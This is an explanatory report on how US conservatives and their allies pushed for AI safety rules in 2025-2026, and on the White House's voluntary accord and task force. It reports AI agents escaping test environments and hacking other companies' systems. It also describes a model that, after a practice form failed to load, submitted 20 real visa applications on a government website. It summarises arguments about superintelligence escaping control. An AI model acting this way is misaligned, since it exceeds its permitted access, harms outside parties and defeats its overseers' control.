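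Humans First asked Trump to listen partly because its supporters were his supporters. That claim is weaker because effective altruists paid the group's first bills and Green Party members organized a protest, though Bannon and dozens of church leaders still signed. Even Schachtel allowed that Bannon's objections to AI might be genuine. Kremer also cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 74 percent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The poll supports her claim that the public is worried, but it covered all Americans, not only Trump's voters.

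Kremer has made a similar argument about her opponents, telling the Washington Examiner that many people who had taken money from the AI industry would not speak out because the industry had "bought and paid for" them. The Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, a pro-Trump organization, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. These funding disputes do not settle whether Washington should approve new models. A full list of Humans First's donors since it left the Center would be more useful for judging its independence, because Kremer was raising money for it in May.

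## Joint appeals with the left against superintelligence

Humans First gave up on a joint movement with the left in April 2026, but Steve Bannon, the best-known signer of its May letter to Trump, has kept sharing platforms with progressives. Since October 2025, he and a few other conservatives have backed several joint appeals for limits on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute organized most of these appeals, so the conservatives were usually joining efforts designed by others.

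### The October 2025 statement

On October 22, 2025, the institute published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Hundreds of public figures signed it, including Prince Harry and the rapper will.i.am, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025).

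Besides Bannon, the signers on the right included Glenn Beck, the talk-show host who co-founded Blaze Media, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also names two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. They signed alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

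The institute made a similar appeal in 2023, asking AI laboratories to pause their most advanced training for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who then founded an AI company, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The 2025 prohibition has no end date but applies only to superintelligence. Moore also distinguished superintelligence from other AI in his 2025 letter to Trump.

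The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition, which countries would have to obey it or how to measure scientific consensus. That made it easy for people with little else in common to sign. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signer, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His reading leaves out the second condition, public support, which a company would still need before building a system it had proved safe.

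A poll the institute released with the statement found that 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported the current unregulated approach. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the 5 percent figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Not everyone who dislikes the lack of regulation wants the race to stop, so the 64 percent figure better measures support for the statement.

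### New Orleans and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026, about 90 people met in a New Orleans Marriott for a secret conference. They did not know who else was coming until they entered the room. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting beside union officials and the activists who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president. Tegmark had invited many of them. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry because one of its directors, Emilia Javorsky, had seen corporate interests come to dominate earlier conferences.

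The schedule in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists several participants from the right. Daniel Cochrane and Wes Hodges came from the Heritage Foundation. Cochrane had written against the state-law moratorium, and Hodges was then acting director of the foundation's technology center. Daniel Bring came from the journal *American Affairs*, and Joe Allen from Bannon's *War Room*. Jeremy Ornstein attended for the Center for AI Safety, and by March he and Allen were both part of Humans First.

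Allen was surprised at how quickly people agreed. They opposed weapons that kill without human involvement, legal personhood for AI, and companies that profit from children's emotional attachment to chatbots. Every position won the approval of at least 94 percent of those present. The organizers had chosen people who were already worried about AI, which makes the agreement less surprising.

The institute published the result on March 4 as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its 33 principles repeat the call to prohibit superintelligence and add many narrower demands. Companies would have to test chatbots for harm to users' mental health before releasing them, and would have to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work. Executives would face criminal penalties if they were responsible for catastrophic harm or for certain products aimed at children. Developers would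 need an independent review before they started building any system whose controllability is in doubt, whereas even Humans First's approval rule would apply later.

Bannon, Beck, Moore and Kim all endorsed the declaration. The Institute for Family Studies and Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders did too, according to the launch release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Supporters from the left included the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen and Progressive Democrats of America. The release does not list Heritage, although two of its staff had gone to New Orleans. In June, Heritage's main paper on AI opposed a pause in development.

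The declaration gives social conservatives more than the October statement did. It would forbid AI to take the place of family, friendship and faith communities, and its preamble, written by the Future of Life Institute, condemns a "race to replace" people as caregivers, companions and workers. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies used stronger language, accusing Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families".

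Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' federation, said her union alone could put only limited pressure on lawmakers over child safety, but that other unions, religious groups and "some allies on the other side of the aisle" might make them nervous. Allen was more cautious, telling the group that nobody could engineer a pro-human movement and that a document like this could only inspire one.

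### Bannon and Sanders in Washington

By April 2026 Tegmark was joking about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). On September 15 Sanders and Bannon appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly, a day-long event that the Future of Life Institute held in Washington. The other speakers included actors, clergy and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The event was meant to persuade Congress to act faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

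Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other and asked for different things. Sanders said regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue but "as American as apple pie", and urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to domestic rules. They agreed about the industry's power. Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", as Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*.

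The event showed Congress that dislike of the AI industry exists in both parties, but it did not produce a bill that both Sanders and Bannon supported. Sanders was about to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, while Bannon had asked Trump in May to require government approval of new models.

### The letter to Senate leaders

The next day, 20 organizations and five individuals sent a much more specific appeal to Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the signers, published it. The signers wanted the government to set binding safety standards for advanced AI and to require independent evaluations of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". That requirement would cover models that a company uses only in-house, which the deployment ban in Hawley's testing bill does not.

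The signers also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. With Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar still negotiating their bill, they warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards. The signers did not ask for a ban on superintelligence.

The Institute for Family Studies was the only social conservative organization to sign the letter. Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI also signed, but most of the others were consumer groups, AI safety groups and progressive organizations such as Demand Progress Action. Signing was a notable step for the institute, which had opposed the moratorium in 2025 mainly to protect children. By signing, it endorsed the view that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

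### The party mix of the attorneys general

State attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders a week later. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) counted 23 states, but its list has 24 once New York is included. The District of Columbia and American Samoa bring the total to 26. Both this letter and the one to the Senate leaders cite incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems.

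The attorneys general asked for federal oversight of safety testing, government investigations, with public findings, of incidents, and international cooperation to pace AI development. They also wanted states to keep their power to oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026).

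The coalition of state attorneys general was barely bipartisan. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) lists 24 states, and only Oklahoma has a Republican attorney general, Gentner Drummond.

By comparison, attorneys general from 36 states and territories signed a November 2025 letter urging Congress not to ban state AI laws, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). Republicans from Idaho, Tennessee, Utah and several other states signed. Oklahoma did not, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*. Republican attorneys general have been much more willing to defend their own power over AI than to ask Washington to use its power. The September letter's sponsor and timing may also have put some of them off. Letitia James of New York, who led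 it, had sued Trump for fraud, and the midterm elections were six weeks away.

### How conservatives make the existential argument

The conservative argument begins with what AI developers admit. Beall, quoted by Hardin, thought it only prudent to listen when researchers warn of extinction and technology executives build bunkers. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, a long essay by the technology writer Jon Stokes, Bannon recalls a technology leader predicting that AI will make all decisions in less than ten years and adding, "Let's just hope it's good AI." If the people who expect to get rich from AI concede that they may lose control of it, everyone else has a reason to stop them. People can follow this argument without technical training or trust in universities or government scientists.

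The mistake would also be permanent. Conservatives often argue that people should be slow to discard what they cannot rebuild, and Bannon applies this to AI. He told Stokes, "There are certain things you can unwind. You can't unwind this."

Bannon also objects to superintelligence that stays under the companies' control, because a few executives would then own the machines that do most of the country's work and make most of its decisions. He warns that this would be "technofeudalism", in which ordinary people would depend on the executives for their living, as people in the Middle Ages depended on lords, and have no way to bargain with them. He says the issue is whether "the tech bros" or the American people will "run the deal".

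These two fears make more sense as alternatives, since a machine that nobody controls cannot keep its owner in power. Superintelligence would endanger everyone if it escaped its makers, and everyone else would lose power to its makers if it obeyed them, so the public has a reason to object before anyone builds it. This argument is weakest where it assumes that control would stay with a few companies. Stokes wants AI that anyone can run on a laptop or a phone, which would spread its power more widely. But wide access would do little for people who fear loss of control, because it would also create more systems that could escape.

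The last part of the argument is moral. Many religious conservatives think it is wrong in itself to build something meant to replace human beings. Bannon told Stokes that the Holy Spirit makes people in the image of God, "and now this is man doing it". Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute compares transhumanism to the serpent's promise in Genesis that Adam and Eve would be "as gods". She welcomes AI that helps people with their work but opposes AI that substitutes for human knowledge, relationships or craft.

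Allen has argued at greatest length against replacing humans with machines. His 2023 book *Dark Aeon* treats transhumanism as a technological religion whose believers expect people to merge with machines or give way to them. Proof that superintelligence is safe would not settle the matter for someone sharing Allen's view, because they would object to machines replacing people even if it happened gently.

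Beck's published concerns are more practical. In his 2023 book *Dark Future*, he warns that automation could disrupt work faster than society can adapt. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, helped him write the book and describes it in Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*.

### The secular argument about loss of control

Most AI safety researchers reach a similar demand without religion. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both atheists, make the best-known version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can't precisely choose the goals of the AI systems they train. Once a system is good enough at AI research, it can improve itself until it is far more capable than any human. It would then pursue whatever goals it has, and even without hating anyone, it would kill people by taking the resources they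 depend on.

The attorneys general offered a modest version of the first step. They pointed out that companies train AI agents by rewarding them for achieving goals, which leads some agents to take reckless measures to finish a task. This mechanism can be seen in current systems, while the later steps remain predictions.

Bannon says that AI companies are "summoning the demon", and Stokes thinks he means the same threat as Yudkowsky. The two arguments overlap on loss of control but differ on what would count as a solution. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to build systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people" and then to advance safely toward superintelligence. If they succeeded and the public agreed, both conditions of the October statement would be met, and Bengio could consistently support going ahead, but Allen could not. Bengio and Allen could both sign in 2025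 because nobody was close to meeting the conditions.

The secular argument can persuade people of any faith or none, but it weakens as safety research improves. The moral argument would still hold after a breakthrough in safety research, but it cannot easily justify a law in a country where many people don't share its view of human nature. Opposition to technofeudalism, or rule by a few companies, may be the most useful common ground, because voters can share it without deciding whether machines could ever be dangerous or sacrilegious. The AI safety movement's recent allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

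### Speculation, China and world government

Stokes, a Christian who runs technology at an AI company, doubts that superintelligence is coming at all. He thinks nobody can know how close it is, and he compares talk of demons to boys telling ghost stories around a campfire. He also argues that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have financial reasons to predict that AI will take over much of human work. He says Altman stands to make billions when OpenAI declares that its AI can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Amodei is telling investors how large Anthropic's market could be. If he is right, their admissions are weaker evidence than Bannon thinks.

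The signers can answer that Hinton, Bengio and Russell do not run companies that sell AI. They can also say that a conditional prohibition would do little harm if superintelligence is impossible, since it would forbid only something that nobody can build. Enforcing it could still do some harm, because officials would have to decide which research leads toward superintelligence and might stop useful work that does not. Stokes was writing before the summer's incidents, when he still found that AI needed extensive human supervision to do reliable work. The technology has advanced a great deal since then. Agents that break out of a test are not superintelligent, but they make it harder to dismiss loss of control as imaginary.

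Republican leaders more often object that limits would let China take the lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said before the September assembly that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Responsible Statecraft reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation "set the global standard".

Bannon replies that the United States should slow China down too, by denying it American chips and technology. Others on the right would negotiate with China. The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* urged Trump to secure an agreement with Xi that would end the "reckless competition" in AI. Signers who believe that nobody can control superintelligence also make the more basic argument that the country that builds it first wins nothing.

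That answer holds only if the belief behind it is true. If the United States stopped alone and China then built a superintelligence that it could control, Johnson's fear would be justified. The October statement does not mention other countries, so it needs to be paired with either Bannon's quarantine or a treaty. Those two measures may conflict. Beijing has little reason to accept limits from a government that is cutting off its access to technology, although it might accept them to end the quarantine.

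Another conservative objection to a treaty is that global limits on AI require something like a world government. Heritage's June paper criticized effective altruists who want a global authority that includes China. None of the joint appeals calls for such an authority, and treaties do not normally create one. In 1987 Ronald Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases, and both countries kept their own governments and armies.

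But the United States left that treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. Inspectors could find a large data center, but they would also need to know what its chips were computing. They might have to look inside private companies in many countries, which would make worries about sovereignty reasonable.

### What the signers still disagree about

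The two sides differ most on China. In May, Sen. Bernie Sanders asked Trump and Xi to let their scientists share technical information and agree on "redlines" for dangerous AI behavior (*Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). Bannon would see much of that exchange as helping an enemy.

They also disagree about work. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a union body, endorsed only the "spirit" of the March principles and added its own statement. It wants stronger labor rights, more collective bargaining and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. The declaration calls for AI's benefits to be "shared broadly", which could mean more jobs to a conservative and higher taxes on AI companies to a progressive.

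People who describe the danger in the same words may still agree on little about what the law should do. Kendal found that he could have written much of an article by Sanders on AI, but he is reluctant to ask for new regulation. He would rather build protections for free speech, due process and privacy into AI systems, though he does not explain who would make companies do it.

Bannon is more willing to use government power, but he wants the president to exercise it. Straight Arrow's *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* reports that Representative Greg Casar, Sanders' partner on the superintelligence bill, wants Congress to set the limits and fund regulators to enforce them. Bannon's approach depends on persuading Trump, who said two days before the assembly that "negative forces" were behind the warnings about AI.

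## The White House response in 2026

Bannon, Kremer and many other conservatives who want AI rules took their case to Trump, so his administration's record is a good test of their influence. The White House did much more about AI safety in 2026 than in 2025. It arranged early access to new models, obtained a safety accord from six companies and set up a task force. But the access program and the accord were voluntary, whereas these conservatives had mostly asked for binding rules. Other causes also usually explain the timing of these steps better than conservative pressure does.

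### Sacks leaves his post

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's AI and cryptocurrency czar in January 2025 and was the tech right's most important ally in the White House. Populists had reason to see him as their main opponent there because he had pressed for the moratorium on state AI laws and favored chip sales to China. He left the post in March 2026 and became a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers.

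Sacks had been a special government employee, a part-time official who may work no more than 130 days in a year. That limit is enough to explain his departure. He also kept some influence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) still described him as a Trump adviser at the end of September.

Sacks's absence may still have mattered. That spring Anthropic told officials about Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, and people less attached to the technology industry handled the response. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the company, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Sacks left at nearly the same time as Mythos appeared, so nobody can say whether the White House would have reacted differently with him in charge.

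### Early access and the June order

In early May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024, under Biden.

Officials were also preparing an executive order on early access. Trump was supposed to sign it in the Oval Office on May 21, six days after the Humans First letter, with technology executives watching. He called off the event, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026).

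He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a draft that had leaked in May. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), identified two notable changes. One gave the commerce secretary a part in the consultations. The other cut the government's period of early access from as many as 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted only 14. After the early-access period, a developer can share the model with "trusted partners", who use it to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

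More than 60 of Trump's allies asked him for compulsory approval. Within three weeks, he had shortened a voluntary review, a change Defense One covered under the headline *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Security officials and Mythos are a better explanation for the order than the letter is. According to Horizon Launchpad, the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting and Wiles pushed for the voluntary approach. Officials had probably started work on it before the letter arrived. Kremer's allies may have made it harder for Trump to drop the order altogether after May 21, but no public evidence shows that they did.

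### The unpublished framework

The June order was the basis for a voluntary security framework, which the White House did not publish. In early September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked for its release, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

This was a smaller request than government approval, but it mattered for any program without penalties. A company that breaks a voluntary promise mainly risks its reputation, and outsiders cannot criticize it for breaking a promise they have never read. Officials have a good reason to keep some test methods secret, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train a model to pass the tests. That reason would not justify hiding which companies had joined or what they had agreed to do.

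### "Hoax" and "globalist"

The debate became much more heated that month, after the resignation at Anthropic and AI executives' call for a slowdown. On September 13, Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, and the next day he dismissed AI risk as a hoax. He has long used "hoax" for accusations he attributes to political enemies, including the investigation of his 2016 campaign's ties to Russia. Many of his supporters would therefore have understood him to mean that political enemies were behind the warnings, as well as that the warnings were false.

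That put conservatives who want safeguards in a difficult position, because they had spent months presenting AI regulation as part of Trump's program and he now associated the case for it with his opponents. The administration made the same association in its memes about effective altruists.

Eight days later, Trump told the United Nations that he rejected "globalist" control of AI and that the United States would keep racing to become the undisputed leader in the technology (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). Of all his statements that month, this one had the most support among conservatives, since Heritage and the populists also oppose a global authority over AI. The administration already held this position in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized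 international control of AI.

The speech did little to settle the argument on the right, because the conservatives who asked for federal safeguards mostly wanted American officials to enforce them. Bannon, for example, could agree with all of its remarks about globalists and still want new models to require government approval.

### China, growth and distrust of executives

Trump refused to sign in May because of China, and the change in the review period from 90 days to 30 illustrates his reasoning. Mahmood estimates a three-month lead over open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. On that estimate, a 90-day review could use up the whole lead, while a 30-day review would use up a third of it. However, a review delays only a model's release. The developer can still use the model internally and train its successor, so a longer review would reduce the country's technical lead by less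 than the comparison suggests. It would do more harm to sales and adoption, which the administration also counts as part of the race.

The second reason is growth. Trump opened the June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), by attributing American leadership to a talented industry and to his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He used the word "stifle" again on September 29, when he introduced an AI-powered website for federal services and predicted that AI would eclipse the Industrial Revolution. On this view, most safety rules discourage investment. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made a slightly different argument at the White House that day, saying, "Safety is how trust is earned." If he is right, some safety measures help growth by making customers more willing to buy, but it is unclear whether companies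 will adopt enough of them without a law.

Bessent offered a third reason, which sounds more populist. On September 22 he refused to let the government become a liability shield for AI companies. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying such protection would be "good business for them, bad business for the American people." A company whose model caused a disaster might argue in court that officials had examined it and found it safe. Humans First wants officials to approve AI products because it distrusts AI executives. Bessent also distrusts them, but he sees that as a reason against approval, which could help them escape blame.

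His concern is reasonable, but Congress could address it when writing the law. Federal approval of high-risk medical devices blocks many lawsuits under state law, while federal approval of brand-name drugs usually does not. An AI approval law could follow the approach used for drugs by stating that a company remains liable for harm even after its model is approved.

Bessent's refusal also resembles the complaint about "amnesty" that Davis and the Alliance for a Better Future had made for more than a year. They may have helped make protection for AI companies unpopular among Republicans. But a treasury secretary has his own reasons for not wanting taxpayers to bear a private company's losses.

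### The four safety points

On September 29, two weeks after the hoax remark, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

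The accord has four points, each describing a layer of control inside or around the company:

1. Developers monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. They watch for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the model does not hack into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
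3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Banks manage risk in much the same way, and the arrangement can catch honest mistakes that one team would miss. It is less useful when a company's leaders want to take a risk, because all four layers answer to the company. The accord sets no level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the accord also has no penalties or timeline, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign. Government examiners, by contrast, can inspect banks' controls and punish failures.

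Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance, whom many populists consider one of their own, also preferred working with the companies to regulating them. The signers conceded that laws might eventually make sense. Amodei called the document only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump.

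The promise about hacking addresses the year's break-ins by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which suggests that those incidents led to the accord. Basu likewise described the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. The four points do not mention children, jobs or the powers of the states, the subjects on which conservative groups had lobbied hardest. The accord covered the main concern only of those conservatives most worried about loss of control, but they had wanted the government to do the checking.

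Conservative pressure may still have affected the timing. The midterm elections were five weeks away, Hawley had asked for a vote on mandatory testing, and Bannon had just appeared at the same event as Sanders. The president might well have wanted a public ceremony about safety for these reasons. But companies facing investigations and lawsuits had their own reasons to attend, and they conceded very little.

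### How the right reacted

Trump's September statements exposed differences among conservatives, though his critics mostly avoided attacking him by name. The Conservative Treehouse, a strongly pro-Trump blog, reposted the accord with a one-sentence introduction. Sundance (2026) filed the post, *President Trump Notes Super Intelligence Team Four Points*, under "Big Government" but offered no criticism.

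AFPI and the Alliance for a Better Future tried to agree with Trump without denying that AI was dangerous. Hawley and the Institute for Family Studies kept asking for binding rules despite his remarks.

By mid-October, even friendly coverage assumed that the danger was real. In the RedState article *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, Christoph (2026) described the task as reining in AI without "kneecapping" the American advantage. The word "hoax" had become hard to defend because the job of Trump's own new task force included responding to AI incidents.

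### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Bessent as members.

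None of the four leaders comes from the groups that campaigned for AI safeguards. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen, and Michael was an executive at Uber. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force is supposed to consult religious organizations and public interest groups as well as companies. This is the clearest sign that the White House had noticed social conservatives, and it gives them a way to be heard, though not a role in leading the Force.

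The Force reports to Trump and Wiles and has no budget or statutory authority, but its leaders have powers in their own agencies. Stan reported that Ferguson had already opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, over agents that escaped their test environments. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents. Including METR is a risk because the accord depends on outside evaluators, and some may hesitate to examine models if they could be investigated for it.

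Clayton may also let the industry create a self-regulatory organization to write safety standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. As chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, he oversaw one such organization, FINRA, the private body that regulates stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires most brokerage firms to belong. An AI company could leave a voluntary body if it disliked a ruling, so an AI equivalent of FINRA would require an act of Congress.

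Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, thought self-regulation could work only if government and other outsiders took part. The Council on Foreign Relations published his article, *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, a week before the task force first met.

### What it had done by December

The Force's first case involved a model that Anthropic had asked to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August and that the department processed none of them. Anthropic reported the episode itself. The Force's leaders responded that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and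 that developers must disclose incidents immediately.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter. The charter started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Members put Michael in charge of designing a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other problems. They also commissioned a risk report from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Sacks, one of the administration's strongest opponents of AI regulation, will help write the report if he still co-chairs the advisers' council. The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

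The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training. On November 12, the AI Task Force discussed standards for developers and how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

The administration's approach is least settled on liability. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) wrote that the administration relied on legal liability to make companies careful. By mid-November the Force was urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, by the software company Emergent.

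The two positions can be compatible. American aviation regulators have long been more lenient with pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes, because the reports help prevent accidents. Similarly, an AI company that reported a mistake could avoid a regulator's fine, while the people it harmed could still sue. Conservatives who campaigned against "AI amnesty" will want to know which penalties a report would cancel, and whether reporting would protect a company that had been reckless.

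Fischer and Presta (2026) observed in *AI Goes Off Script* that, at the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report. The Force's 120 days end on February 12, 2027, when Hawley and other Republicans who want binding rules will be in the minority in both chambers.

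## Campaign money and Republican voters

Republicans who want binding AI rules risk angering both Trump and a wealthy industry. In July 2026 the nonprofit Public First Action offered a $15 million program to help conservatives who had backed AI safeguards. Its largest known donor is the AI company Anthropic. Public First Action's main rival, the super PAC Leading the Future, had more money and wanted lighter rules. Most of the Republicans that either side backed in close races lost in November, but Republicans of every kind lost close races in that election.

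### The $15 million program

Two former congressmen run the nonprofit Public First Action. Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, also speaks for Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, was the first chair of AFPI's AI team. Public First Action funds three super PACs: Defending Our Values for Republicans, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and the bipartisan Public First.

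The program opened with more than $7 million in advertising for Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Ashley Moody of Florida, and Representative Byron Donalds of Florida, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Some of the remaining money was for polling conservatives about AI. Public First Action also planned ads for a dozen Republicans who had supported tighter controls on chips and other sensitive technology, and for members who had helped keep preemption out of the defense bill.

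Stewart's message was populist. He said that the people who run AI companies had spent millions telling Washington that "any guardrail is an attack on innovation", but that Republicans knew better. During Utah's primaries he had sounded milder, telling Deseret News (2026) that he wanted "reasonable guidelines for AI development".

The program defined safeguards so loosely that a Republican could earn an ad by voting for chip curbs without supporting any rule for American AI developers. Defending Our Values had taken the same approach in February, when it advertised for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

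Hawley's next election is not until 2030, so the ads could not help him win in November. They could reward him and show his colleagues that supporting AI rules brings friendly publicity. Donalds was a stranger choice, because Leading the Future had already set aside $5 million for his campaign for governor of Florida. Both networks therefore promoted Donalds, one as a supporter of AI regulation and the other as an ally against a patchwork of state laws.

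### Who paid

Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of this in February. On July 21, four days after news of the Republican program, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million. If no one else gave in between, this brought the company's share to about 40 percent of the total. Most of the nonprofit's other donors are unknown.

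Public First Action may use Anthropic's money for public education and policy work but not to influence any candidate's election. For two months, most news coverage had assumed the money could be used that way. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported in April that the company disclosed the restriction only after a reporter asked about the law against political contributions by government contractors.

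The restriction matters less than it seems, because when one donor pays for education, the nonprofit can save other donors' money for elections. Education spending also raises the amount the nonprofit can spend on elections. Under tax rules, politics cannot be the main activity of a nonprofit like this one, and lawyers usually take this to mean that politics must stay below half of its spending. A group that spends $60 million can therefore put just under $30 million into elections. If it spends another $40 million on education, the limit rises to just under $50 million.

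Education and campaigning can also be hard to tell apart. Public First Action ran an ad that said New Jersey "needs leaders like" Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. The ad did not tell anyone how to vote, so it may not count as political activity under tax law.

Anthropic's staff gave about $3.2 million directly to the three super PACs, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, according to the donor records in Citation Needed's *Public First*. That was roughly a quarter of what the super PACs had raised by about the middle of 2026, when the records end.

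The same records show that $6.5 million of the super PACs' first $23.3 million in spending supported Republican candidates, while $13.2 million supported one Democrat, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores. Almost two-thirds of the rest supported Republicans. Defending Our Values spent the most on Carlos De La Cruz in Texas ($1.5 million), followed by Celeste Maloy in Utah, Rhett Marques in Alabama, Scott Singer in Florida and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, at $800,000 to $1 million each. Maloy once worked for Stewart and succeeded him in Congress, so AI policy may not have been the only reason for choosing her.

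### Leading the Future's larger budget

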